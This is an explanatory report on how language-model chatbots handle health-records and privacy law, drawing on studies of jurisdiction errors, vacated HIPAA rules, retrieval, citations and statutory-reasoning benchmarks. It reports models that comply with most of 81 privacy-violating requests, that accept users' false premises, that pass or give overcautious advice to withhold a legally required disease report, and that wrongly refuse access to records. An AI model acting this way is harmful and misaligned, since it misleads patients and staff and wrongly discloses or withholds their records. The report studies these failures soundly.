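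Users can reveal their country by accident through their wording. A clerk in Melbourne who writes "My Health Record" rather than "patient file" has more or less told the model that she is in Australia.

Choosing the right country is not enough where federal and state laws cover different cases. Wang and Suresh recorded only the country or region, so they would have counted a reply that cited the wrong Australian Act as Australian. A chatbot would be wrong to send a patient of a Victorian public hospital to the federal Privacy Act instead of the state's Freedom of Information Act, and the patient would have little reason to suspect the error.

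The obvious remedy for missing facts is to ask the user for them. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, built a system that has users select their location and then asks about other missing facts before it analyses the problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example of a good response to a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. In that example, the system offers to explain the usual steps, but asks where the tenant lives and when she gave notice before it states any deadline. Wang and Suresh recognise that constant questions are tiresome, and suggest that a model that has to answer at once start by stating which country's rules it is assuming.

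### Two laws and one disease report

Even when the jurisdiction is clear, a model may apply one law and overlook another. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving infectious diseases that doctors must report to the authorities. A user asked about disclosing patient information without consent. The drafted answer discussed confidentiality and authorised disclosure, then advised that if the patient does not consent, it is generally best to "hold the report until consent is obtained" to avoid violating privacy.

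The researchers gave this draft to a small LLM with about four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), along with rules for reviewing it. The model rated the advice "Safe", with "no apparent compliance issue". A version of the same model with extra training in medical review rejected the draft and identified the advice to withhold the report as the violation.

The advice is wrong because it treats a privacy rule as a general duty of secrecy. HIPAA permits specified disclosures to public health authorities without authorisation, but someone who remembers only its default rule will think that consent is always necessary. The duty to report usually comes from state law, so a doctor who asks only whether HIPAA allows the report will learn that she may send it, but not that she must. By contrast, Australian law permitted the genetics letter but did not require it.

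Caution is a poor guide here. By waiting for consent, which seems safer, the doctor would breach the reporting law and delay the health department in tracing other people at risk.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* presents this case because the two versions of the model disagreed about it, so the case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. A much larger model might have caught the problem. But the draft could fool a human reviewer too, since most of it was about the right topics and the bad advice sounded responsible.

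### Questions that contain a mistake

Users sometimes get the law wrong. For example, an Australian psychiatrist might ask a chatbot to write a letter refusing a patient access to his file because the patient already has copies from another clinic. That is not a valid ground for refusal. The chatbot should correct this mistake first, because just writing the letter would help the psychiatrist refuse wrongfully.

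Models vary widely in how well they challenge false premises. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 51 questions with false premises about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of them, but most of the other models tended to accept them. Models that knew little about the subject also tended to miss the false statements. If the same holds for privacy law, users should be most careful with state health-records Acts, which probably appear much less in training data than HIPAA does.

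A mistaken premise is harder to catch when it comes as part of a story. In one *DLawBench* consultation, the client was convinced that something was legally invalid. The model accepted the theory, asked questions to confirm it, and put the unsupported conclusion in its memo. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that models may turn a client's unverified account into legal analysis that favours the client. If Dr Y had told a chatbot that the sergeant was phoning about an urgent safety risk, as she later argued, a model with this tendency might have assured her that the threat exception applied. The better response would have been to ask what the sergeant had actually said.

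### Legal problems that nobody raises

The users discussed so far knew they had a legal question, but someone who asks a chatbot to write an email or summarise a file may not be thinking about the law. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested this situation with 81 requests that they say would breach HIPAA or the GDPR if the model complied. The requests covered eight kinds of violation, including disclosure to people with no right to the information, sharing more than necessary, misdirected emails and releases on social media.

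The researchers first made each request with no warning about privacy. Fifteen models, mostly from 2025, went ahead in an average of 86% of the 81 cases. The requests also told the models to produce only the text, without comments, which might have discouraged them from raising concerns. But when the researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell only to 84%.

GPT-4o scored the replies and agreed with two physicians on 93% of a sample of 200. Scoring errors are therefore unlikely to explain such a high failure rate.

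A model that can answer a legal question may still fail to recognise the same issue when it arises in a task. It might correctly explain that a clinic needs authorisation to send test results to a patient's employer, and still write the covering email when someone asks for one. The plain requests can't show whether the models didn't know the rules or knew them and failed to connect them with the task. The distinction makes little difference to a records office, because if a chatbot drafts a letter to accompany records and raises no objection, the clerk learns nothing about whether the release is lawful.

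The test has two weaknesses. All 81 requests were meant to be violations, so it doesn't measure how often models would obstruct a lawful disclosure. Pan and colleagues also describe the GDPR as forbidding the processing of personal data without consent, when consent is only one of its exceptions for health data, an error that resembles the one in the advice about disease reports. If the scenarios rest on the same assumption, a few of the supposed breaches may have been lawful, though probably not the eight about releasing patient information on social media.

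## Outdated law, incomplete retrieval and invented citations

Even when a user describes the facts properly and picks the right law, a chatbot can answer from the wrong text. Suppose a patient dies, and the local medical examiner asks her clinic for her records, which mention a miscarriage. The practice manager asks a chatbot whether the HIPAA Privacy Rule requires the examiner to first sign an attestation, a formal statement about why he wants the records. HHS adopted that requirement in 2024, but a federal court set it aside in June 2025, so an answer based on the 2024 wording would be wrong.

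The model can get the Rule from memory, from a file the manager uploads, or from passages that software retrieves from a document store or the web. All three routes can lead to the outdated answer.

### Vacated but still in print

According to an HHS fact sheet, the 2024 amendments barred covered entities from disclosing records for the purpose of investigating or punishing anyone for the mere act of seeking, obtaining, providing or facilitating lawful reproductive health care. A record holder generally had to presume that care provided by someone else was lawful. Health oversight bodies, courts, law enforcement, coroners and medical examiners requesting information about reproductive health care had to attest that they did not want it for a banned purpose.

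On 18 June 2025, in *Purl v. HHS*, a federal district court in Texas vacated (cancelled) most of these amendments. An appeal court dismissed the appeal on 10 September, according to Kreick and Tanabe's *HIPAA Reproductive Healthcare Privacy Rule Remains Vacated After Appeals Closed* (2025). Some changes to patients' privacy notices survived, and providers had to comply with those by 16 February 2026. The clinic can therefore give information to medical examiners under the Rule's ordinary permission, without an attestation. State law may even require it to hand over the records.

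On 9 June 2026, almost a year after the ruling, the eCFR still printed the cancelled section, *§ 164.509 Uses and disclosures for which an attestation is required*, in full. The text ends with a reference to its adoption in April 2024 and does not mention the court's order. Leloudis (2025), in *Final Update on the 2024 HIPAA Final Rule Regarding Reproductive Health*, explains that the provisions remain in the text but "hold no power". A reader who has the complete text of a regulation may therefore not know that a court has cancelled it.

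### Memory and uploaded files

When a model answers from memory, its answer depends on when its training data ended and what people were writing about before then. If the data ended in 2023, the manager would get the correct answer, that no attestation is necessary, but only because the data predates the requirement. With a model trained on text from 2024, the answer would probably be that she needs one. A more recent model's training data may include both the requirement and the ruling, but its answer still might not reflect the ruling. The manager can't tell from the reply which of these happened.

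If she waits for a form that no law requires, her refusal is wrongful and delays an inquiry into a death. The same outdated text can also mislead a patient into expecting too much privacy. Someone who travelled to another state for a lawful abortion might ask whether HIPAA stops her doctor from helping investigators at home. A model's answer based on the 2024 text would be yes, but only the ordinary limits on disclosure to law enforcement apply, unless state law protects her more strongly.

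A model could also overcorrect. If it has learned only that a court vacated the 2024 rule, its answer may wrongly include the changes to privacy notices among the provisions that lapsed, and a hospital that relied on the answer would miss a duty that is still in force.

Uploading the regulation deals with gaps in the model's memory, but the uploaded text may not be current law. A manager who downloaded the Privacy Rule from the eCFR in June 2026 and uploaded it would have included the vacated section. The model could then quote that section exactly, making its wrong answer look better supported than before. An uploaded file can also be old, as the Privacy Act may have been in the test of ChatGPT-4. The model cannot detect that a newer version exists unless that information is in the file or the user provides it.

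Uploading a long document also doesn't guarantee that the model reads all of it. Some products search the file and pass on only the passages that seem relevant, so the upload has all the problems of retrieval.

### How a search can miss the court's ruling

*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical retrieval process, built for a system that predicts which hospital bills an insurer will refuse to pay. The steps of this process show what could happen to the manager's question if someone put HHS's fact sheet and the text of the Privacy Rule into a similar document store.

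The software first cuts each document into slightly overlapping passages of about 1,200 characters. HHS placed a notice about the court's ruling at the top of its fact sheet but left the rest unchanged, in the present tense. The explanation of attestations comes several thousand characters below the notice, so no passage would contain both.

The software then ranks the passages in two ways. BM25, a keyword method, favours passages that contain the question's words, especially rare ones. The other method turns the question and each passage into lists of 384 numbers representing their meaning, and favours passages whose numbers are close to the question's. The notice about the ruling contains neither "attestation" nor "medical examiner", so it would rank low on keywords, though it might rank somewhat higher on meaning.

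Next, the software merges the 30 best passages from each ranking. Campos and colleagues use a formula called reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage a score of 1/(*k* + rank) for each list it appears in and adds the scores. With *k* set to 60, the usual value, a passage on attestations that came first in both lists would score 2/61, or about 0.033. If the notice came 20th in one list and did not appear in the other, it would score 1/80, or about 0.013.

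The model receives only the five highest-scoring passages. The vacated section of the regulation, which is all about attestations, is long enough to fill about four, and HHS's explanation would fill at least one more. The model could therefore receive five passages from government sources that all indicate the examiner must sign, and nothing about *Purl*.

This example is hypothetical, and a different search might find the notice. Campos and colleagues also use a technique that could help, in which an LLM adds a short description of the source document to each passage before it is indexed. If the description included the fact that a court had vacated the rule, every passage would carry that warning. But their descriptions are meant to identify things like the insurer and the type of benefit, so somebody would have to make sure they also covered legal status.

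Retrieval can miss definitions and exceptions in the same way. Section 164.512 of the Privacy Rule permits disclosures that are "required by law", but the definition of that phrase is in section 164.103. A question about a subpoena will probably match the permission much better than the definition, and the model may then have to guess which kinds of subpoena the phrase covers.

A search can also return the wrong document because the right one isn't in the store. In Campos and colleagues' sample report, the bill went to an insurer called Harvest Grove. The report correctly states that the store had no Harvest Grove rule on getting approval in advance. But it also takes its conditions for covering an expensive drug from a file named after three other insurers, and recommends sending evidence to satisfy them. The insurers are fictional, but the same mistake could easily happen with real laws.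 A store without Victoria's Health Records Act would still return five passages on health privacy, perhaps all from the federal Act.

Web searches add further difficulties because the results mix official texts with news, commentary and AI-written answers, so a person can rely on an AI answer without opening a chatbot. In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*).

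### A deadline that has not changed yet

A model with web search can also apply a new rule before it takes effect. In November 2026 HHS published a large revision of the Privacy Rule. According to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, the revision cuts the time a covered entity has to answer patients' requests for their own records from 30 days to 15 calendar days. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, also reports the 15-day limit.

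According to Gayed, the rule takes effect on 19 January 2027 and organisations must comply by 19 July 2027, though someone who reads only the headlines could easily think the new limit already applies. In early December 2026, a clinic that took 20 days to answer had therefore not missed the federal deadline. A chatbot that told the patient otherwise would be applying a real rule before organisations had to comply with it.

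From July 2027, models will be more likely to make the opposite mistake and give the old 30-day limit. That limit will still appear in older web pages and clinic policies, and so in models' training data. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports that HHS took almost six years to turn its proposal into a final rule. Models may therefore have learned about the 15-day limit from articles that described it only as a proposal.

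Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published its review of the new rule on 3 December 2026 under the title *Department of Health and Human Services*. Users need to know when a rule takes effect and when compliance becomes compulsory, as well as what it requires, but a retrieved passage may contain the requirement without the dates.

### Citing a summary of the law

The claim-denial system also has an LLM that reviews each report for compliance with HIPAA and the GDPR. The LLM supports its conclusions on HIPAA by citing passages such as "summary_HIPAA.md#41", the 41st passage of a file that summarises the Privacy Rule. The number identifies the passage inside the system, but a lawyer can't look it up in the regulation.

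The sample report gives three pieces of advice on handling the report, with a citation for each, and quotes part of each cited passage. The citations look convincing at first, but no longer do once one reads the passages.

| Advice in the sample report | What the cited passage covers | Does the printed text support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff may view the report, and they must not share it outside the organisation | The "minimum necessary" standard and its exceptions | No. One exception is for disclosures to a provider for treatment, which can be outside the organisation |
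| Keep the report secure and do not add identifying details | Details to remove so that data no longer identify anyone | Partly |
| A qualified person must make the final decision on the claim | Disclosures permitted without the patient's authorisation | No. It does not mention human review |

The first and third pieces of advice may be good practice, but the citations present them as HIPAA requirements, which the printed passages do not contain.

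Even when a summary supports a statement, it is weaker authority than the regulation. The printed passage on the minimum necessary standard breaks off after two exceptions, for treatment and for disclosures to patients or their representatives. Section 164.502(b) of the regulation lists more, including one for disclosures that another law requires. A hospital that relied on the printed text could leave out parts of a record that a court had ordered it to produce in full. The model may have received more of the passage than the report prints, but a reader checking the citation would see only the shortened version.

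A reader also can't tell from the citation how old the summary is, or whether anyone has updated it since *Purl* or the November 2026 revision. With a section number, the reader could at least look up the current wording and check for court rulings. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on how complete and current its documents are, and that its compliance review does not establish legal compliance.

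### Citations that exist but do not support the claim

The researchers tested the system on 100 invented insurance claims. The reports contained 216 citations to insurers' policies, and 214 of them pointed to passages the search had returned. Neither of the other two pointed to a made-up document. This suggests that a system can nearly eliminate invented sources by making the model cite numbered passages and having software check the numbers.

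But the test did not measure whether the passages supported the statements that cited them. The sample report's citation for human review would pass an equivalent test, since the passage exists and the search returned it. A system with "99% valid citations" could therefore still misstate its sources often.

Invented citations and real citations that don't support the claim need different checks. Suppose a clinic's letter refuses a patient her records because she already has copies from elsewhere. If the letter cites "45 CFR 164.531", anyone who looks it up will find that the section does not exist. If it cites section 164.524, which does exist and covers patients' access to their records, the reader has to read the section to discover that it contains no such ground for refusal. A busy clerk may well stop after seeing that the section exists and concerns the right topic.

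Lawyers have had trouble with both. In the best-known case of invented sources, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). By February 2026, a US appeal court was noting that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were still the most common problem in court incidents up to December 2025, but that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

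Correcting a fabricated quotation can leave the legal error in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but kept the false statements of law.

The vacated HIPAA section would pass both checks because it exists and supports, word for word, the claim that a medical examiner must sign an attestation. A reader would catch the mistake only by also checking whether the section was still in force.

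### What researchers measured in 2024

The most quoted figures still come from two studies by overlapping groups at Stanford and elsewhere. Both tested models that are now obsolete, but they remain useful as history because each covers one of the ways a model gets legal information.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked models to answer specific questions from memory about randomly chosen US federal court cases, such as which court decided a case or whether two cases agreed. They checked answers to the simpler questions against court data. For some harder questions, they asked repeatedly and looked for contradictions, which can show that a model is making things up but can't confirm that it is right. GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers and Llama 2 in 88%. The models did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones, as one would expect if they were recalling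 training data.

The second study, by Magesh and colleagues, tested retrieval. They put about 200 questions to commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4 without such a tool, and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The commercial tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, and GPT-4 in 43%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also quotes the 17% to 33% range. Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but not enough to justify the vendors' claims to have eliminated them.

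Ask Practical Law AI, one of the tools at the bottom of that range, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, and not answering can lower a tool's hallucination rate.

These percentages include answers that misdescribed real cases, so they don't show that a third of the citations were invented. The first study also asked about details that few people would expect anyone to know by heart. The questions covered US law in general, mostly court decisions, rather than access to health records. The percentages shouldn't be quoted as error rates for the chatbots of late 2026, which are far more capable and can often search for the law themselves. The claim-denial test is much more recent, but it measured only whether citations existed, in one system using one open-weight model. To find out how much has changed since 2024, researchers would have to put comparable questions to current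 chatbots and score both their statements of the law and their citations.

### Why 2,334 cases are not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem and that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", although people sometimes cite such totals as evidence of how unreliable chatbots are.

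The database can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people have prepared with AI. The 2,334 bad documents would be 12% of the total if it were 20,000, but about one in 8,600 if it were 20 million.

The numerator is also incomplete. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer caught before filing. The United States has particularly strong coverage because its court records are easier to get, so a comparison between countries would partly measure access to documents.

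The recent trend is more informative than the total. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would have about 200, although some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. This is plausible, especially since lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But users may also have become more careful about checking citations, and judges may have stopped writing about every fake case they see. A shift from invented cases to misdescribed real ones could also lower the count, because misdescriptions are harder to spot.

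Matthew Lee, an English barrister, is less reassured. His own collection of British incidents reached 100 entries in October 2026, and in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) he writes that he had expected the technology to have largely solved the problem by then. About 64% of the entries involve people representing themselves, and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these figures do not establish comparative error rates, so they do not show that lawyers use AI more reliably. Some entries are also only suspected or disputed cases.

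Both collections depend on legal proceedings, which is their main limitation for health records. If a clinic writes to a patient refusing to release her file and cites a section that does not exist, she will probably believe the letter or complain to the clinic, and a judge is unlikely ever to see it. A judge is also unlikely to see an invented exception used to justify releasing a file to an employer, particularly if the patient never finds out.

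## Applying definitions, cross-references and exceptions

Once a chatbot has the right law and its current text, it still has to apply that text to the facts, which lawyers call statutory reasoning. This is hard because statutes give familiar phrases unfamiliar meanings, often define them in other sections, and include exceptions that have their own exceptions. Early LLMs often failed at it even when given a short statute. Current models are much better, although most of the evidence comes from tax, bankruptcy and contract law.

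### A patient asks for her therapist's notes

In this invented example, a patient asks an American psychologist's practice, which is a covered entity, for "all my therapist's notes". The psychologist writes up each session in the patient's electronic chart, including what the patient said about her father. The psychologist also analyses those conversations in a notebook kept in a locked drawer. One page of the notebook records the patient's score on a depression questionnaire, which the psychologist used to decide that they should meet weekly. The practice manager asks a chatbot whether the patient can have everything.

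Section 164.524 of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§164.524 Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026), gives patients a right to inspect and copy health information about themselves in a "designated record set", except for psychotherapy notes and information compiled for legal proceedings. Most of this file doesn't fall under the psychotherapy notes exception, but someone who read no further would probably conclude that a therapist's notes do and that the patient can't have them.

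Nothing in that rule indicates that "psychotherapy notes" has a special meaning. The meaning is in eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*, which applies to the whole subpart. Notes have to meet three conditions:

1. A mental health professional recorded them.
2. They document or analyse a conversation in a counselling session.
3. They are separate from the rest of the patient's medical record.

The text joins the third condition to the others with "and", so notes that meet only the first two do not count. The definition also excludes information such as medication details, session times, test results, and any summary of the diagnosis, symptoms or treatment plan.

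The definition of "designated record set" covers a provider's medical and billing records, and any other records the provider uses to make decisions about patients.

| Item | Psychotherapy notes? | Does the patient have a right to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chart entry on what she said about her father | No, because it is not separate from the medical record | Yes |
| Analysis of the same conversation in the notebook | Yes | No |
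| Questionnaire score in the notebook | No, because the definition excludes test results | Yes, because the psychologist used it to make a decision about her |
| Bill showing session times | No | Yes |

The answer for the chart entry depends on the word "and" in the definition of psychotherapy notes. If a model read it as "or", the entry would count as psychotherapy notes because it documents a counselling session, and the practice would wrongly refuse to release it. In section 164.524, "and" joins the exception for psychotherapy notes to the one for legal proceedings, but information has to fit only one of them. A model that required both would conclude that the patient had a right to the notebook unless the psychologist had also compiled it for a court case.

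The order of the steps also matters. The questionnaire score does not fall under the exception, even though it is in a separate notebook, because the definition excludes it. A model that stopped after checking the three conditions would miss this exclusion and wrongly withhold the score.

Before replying, the practice should check whether any other ground for refusal in section 164.524 applies, such as a licensed professional's judgment that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. It should also check whether state law gives the patient wider access. Although she has no right to the analysis in the notebook, the exception does not by itself forbid the psychologist to show it to her. The practice should check the wording again once HHS's November 2026 revision takes effect.

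### Tax cases and made-up laws

The best-known test of this skill, SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), uses tax law and has been online since 2020. It contains nine sections of the US tax code, lightly edited to make them self-contained and unambiguous, and 376 short cases about taxpayers. The model has to decide whether a statement about the law is correct in 276 of the cases and calculate someone's tax in the other 100.

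Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, gave GPT-3 100 of the yes-or-no cases. It got 71 right at best, compared with 59 for the best earlier system and 50 for always giving the same answer. In one case, Alice had married Bob's father, and GPT-3 had to decide whether she was related to Bob under a subparagraph covering a "father or mother". It correctly worked out that she was his stepmother but wrongly answered yes, even though stepmothers were in the next subparagraph.

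It was hard to tell where such errors came from. The tax code was evidently in GPT-3's training data, since the model could identify eight of the nine sections from their text. But its recall of federal law was poor, and it never reproduced a section exactly when the researchers asked it to recite one. GPT-3 could therefore have answered SARA questions correctly from memory, or incorrectly because a faulty memory overrode the text in the prompt.

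Blair-Stanek and colleagues dealt with this by inventing statutes out of nonsense words. In one, a "rolang" means any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines "soultratessly", and subsection (c) defines "parkinse" to include any "portle". They asked GPT-3 whether subsection (b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle. GPT-3 answered that it does, which is wrong because portles come under subsection (c).

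Testing a model on an invented statute separates reasoning from recall because no training data could contain the answer. The model has to get it from the statute or guess. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) uses a similar method for court decisions, replacing real case names and citations with artificial ones.

GPT-3 got 78% of the questions right on the smallest invented statutes and generally did worse on larger ones. In one set of 9,000 runs, it made 2,272 errors, and in 2,204 of them it decided that a provision applied when it didn't. In an access decision, that kind of error would lead to a wrongful refusal if the provision were the psychotherapy-notes exception, or to a wrongful disclosure if it were a permission to disclose.

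Rewriting the statutes as plain numbered sentences did not improve GPT-3's performance, so their format was not the problem. Two worked examples greatly improved its score, to 100% on the smallest statutes but only 81% on the largest ones in that test.

The invented statutes had no exceptions or negatives, which are part of what makes real statutes difficult. Their nonsense words also had no ordinary meaning that could conflict with the statutory definition, whereas "psychotherapy notes" does. A model could apply the definition of a nonsense word like "rolang" perfectly and still assume that anything a therapist writes is a psychotherapy note.

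### Finding the right subsection

A model also has to find the text a citation refers to. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested this with questions a paralegal should almost never get wrong, such as what the text of a given subsection is or where a statute defines a term.

On the shortest documents, GPT-4 averaged 92.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added later, averaged 97%. Scores fell as documents got longer. GPT-4o dropped from 94% on the shortest to 50% on the longest, which had up to 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 may have had an advantage because the test was online before their training ended.

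In one task, the researchers changed a detail in a real federal statute, for example by raising a number by one or replacing "and" with "or", and asked the model to quote the changed subsection. GPT-4-turbo quoted the original law instead in 44 of 1,000 trials, and GPT-4o did so in 10. At those rates, a practice manager who pasted in an amended HIPAA section could occasionally have got an answer based on the old version.

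A model may be able to look up a subsection but not apply it. Extra training on lookup tasks brought GPT-3.5's score on them close to 100%, but raised its score on SARA's yes-or-no cases only from 54% to 61%.

### How much better models have become

Newer models score much higher on the same tests.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| SARA, yes or no | GPT-3: 71% | Gemini 3 Pro: 95% |
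| SARA, exact tax | GPT-4o: 10% | GPT-5.1: 82% |
| LegalBench | GPT-3.5: 64% | Claude Fable 5: 89% |

The newer SARA figures come from *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), which put all the statutes in the prompt. The yes-or-no comparison is approximate, because GPT-3 answered only 100 of the cases. Even so, a model that gets 95% right can't often confuse neighbouring provisions, as GPT-3 did. Newer models rarely fail to apply a short, clear provision to simple facts.

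Calculating the exact tax is a stricter test, since one missed rule usually changes the amount. GPT-4o scored 10% on this task, but 82% when it only had to translate the facts into code for a program that already contained the tax rules. It had mostly understood the facts, but usually could not apply the rules and complete the arithmetic without error.

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested a rule that accepted an answer only when two separate runs agreed. GPT-5 alone got 76 of the 100 tax amounts right and 24 wrong. With the rule, it got 73 right and 9 wrong and left 18 unanswered. The rule cut the number of wrong answers by 15 and the number of correct answers by three, but GPT-5 still gave the same wrong amount twice in nine cases.

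*LegalBench* (2023) is a much broader collection of tests that includes SARA. According to *Thomson* (2026), 40 contributors assembled its 162 tasks and 89,485 questions. About two-thirds of the questions involve interpreting legal texts, many of them contracts, and only 2.5% ask for a conclusion from facts and rules. Its overall score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can reach the right answer on an access request.

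On 13 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had 86.02%, so the best score has risen by less than three points since then. The test itself may be limiting scores. One question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. Vals AI calls it tricky because both Rule 4 and Rule 5 deal with notice. The expected answer depends on reading the question as being about the first notice of a lawsuit, so a model can lose marks without misunderstanding the law.

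### Familiar cases with new numbers

SARA has been public for years, so newer models may have seen its cases in training. To check, Kordjamshidi and colleagues mixed original cases with reworded versions and asked models to pick out the originals. After an adjustment for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o at most 29%.

The researchers then changed numbers in the cases, in the tax rules, or in both, and recalculated the correct answers. On yes-or-no questions that required a calculation, GPT-5 scored 98% on the original versions, 85% when only the cases or only the rules changed, and 73% when both did. GPT-4o stayed at about 80% throughout. Rewording the cases without changing the numbers made little difference to most models.

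Memorisation probably explains some of GPT-5's drop, but perhaps not all of it. In the changed cases, the wrong amounts were only about 1% to 5% away from the right ones, which may have made them harder to reject. The drop with both changes was also smaller, from 80% to 74%, when GPT-5 had to calculate the tax itself.

HHS's new 15-day limit for answering patients' requests is an amendment of this kind to health-records law. It changes one number in a rule that appears many times in models' training data. Applying the new limit takes far less arithmetic than a tax return, so a current model given the new text should usually get it right. But a high score on the familiar version of a rule is weak evidence that a model will apply the amended version correctly.

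### When several rules interact

The request for the therapist's notes needed only a few steps. Other access requests need more, for instance when a patient has moved between states or when a file contains several kinds of specially protected information. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) uses US bankruptcy law to study how models perform as the number of steps increases.

People who file for bankruptcy can keep some of their property, such as a car up to a certain value. The model has to work out which state's rules apply based on where the person lived in the 730 days before filing. It then has to match each possession to the exemptions that could cover it, apply the dollar limits, and find the combination that protects the most property, given that claiming one exemption can rule out another. Lawyers encoded the rules so that software could compute the correct answers.

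The researchers tested 13 models and scored them with F1, which penalises both missed items and wrongly included ones. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5 scored 0.92 at matching possessions to exemptions in the easiest set and 0.55 in the hardest, where no model scored above 0.63 on any task.

The models handled each complication better alone than in combination. The reasoning models chose the applicable exemptions almost perfectly when the debtor had one past address, but their scores fell sharply when the debtor had four. On the simpler tasks, the three strongest models' scores barely dropped when the case included irrelevant facts, such as a savings account in the debtor's name that belonged to a 14-year-old nephew. The same kinds of facts lowered scores substantially when the models had to produce the complete plan.

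Models usually did better when a person had solved the earlier steps for them. But several of the reasoning models became worse at calculating how much property would remain unprotected after they received the correct exemptions or dollar limits. The researchers suspect that training rewards these models for working through a problem from start to finish, so a partial solution disrupts them. A clerk who gives a chatbot a correct interim conclusion therefore still needs to check how the chatbot used it.

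The newest models in this test date from 2025, and models from late 2026 would probably score higher, so the 0.63 is best treated as evidence of where GPT-5 and other models of that time struggled.

### Professional legal work

Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark in which models work through a folder of files and produce a legal document. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* listed results for 44 models on 19 November 2026, using 120 tasks that Harvey has not published. Two LLMs grade each document against a list of criteria, and a model passes a task only if its document meets every criterion.

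Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96% of the criteria but passing only 27% of the tasks. Both figures are possible because small chances of failure add up. If a task had 30 independent criteria and a model had a 96% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 30 only about 29% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar gap when it ran the benchmark itself in July. Claude Fable 5 led that run, meeting 94% of the criteria and passing 14% of the tasks. The two sets of results are not directly comparable.

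Which percentage matters more depends on the use. A draft that meets 96% of the criteria helps a lawyer who will revise it anyway. For a practice about to release a file, the unmet 4% could be a formatting error or the exception that forbids the release.

A high rank on one legal test doesn't guarantee a high rank on another. Claude Fable models hold the top two places on LegalBench, but Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5% of Harvey's tasks in November.

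### Would the gains carry over to health records?

There are good reasons to think language models would apply the definition of psychotherapy notes correctly. The definition is two sentences long and involves no arithmetic, so it resembles SARA's yes-or-no cases more than its tax calculations. Data privacy and cybersecurity was also one of the stronger areas on Harvey's benchmark. The five best models met 97.7% to 98.8% of the criteria in that area, although the average across all models was only 22.5% of tasks passed. Vals AI does not report how many of those tasks concerned health records.

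But the statutory tests use simplified law. SARA uses a version of the tax code edited to remove ambiguity. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions with subjective standards such as "reasonably necessary", and either deleted references to outside laws or copied in the relevant text. Health-privacy law has many such standards and references, including HIPAA's reference to disclosures that are "required by law".

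The tests also leave out some of the work a user would have to do. For SARA's yes-or-no cases, *LegalBench* gives the model the specific provision to apply, so nobody has to find it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that benchmarks like this one measure how well models reason after someone has done a lawyer's preparation. The scores may be a reasonable guide for a lawyer who uses a chatbot, but nobody has established how they relate to the chatbot's performance for someone without a lawyer. A hospital's privacy officer is probably closer to the first case, and a patient or receptionist to the second.

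A current chatbot would probably handle the psychotherapy-notes question well if it received both sections and a full description of the file. If it received only "Can she have her therapist's notes?", it might well give the obvious answer. Researchers have also tested models on HIPAA cases directly, which is better evidence than any score on tax law.

### Does the explanation show how the model decided?

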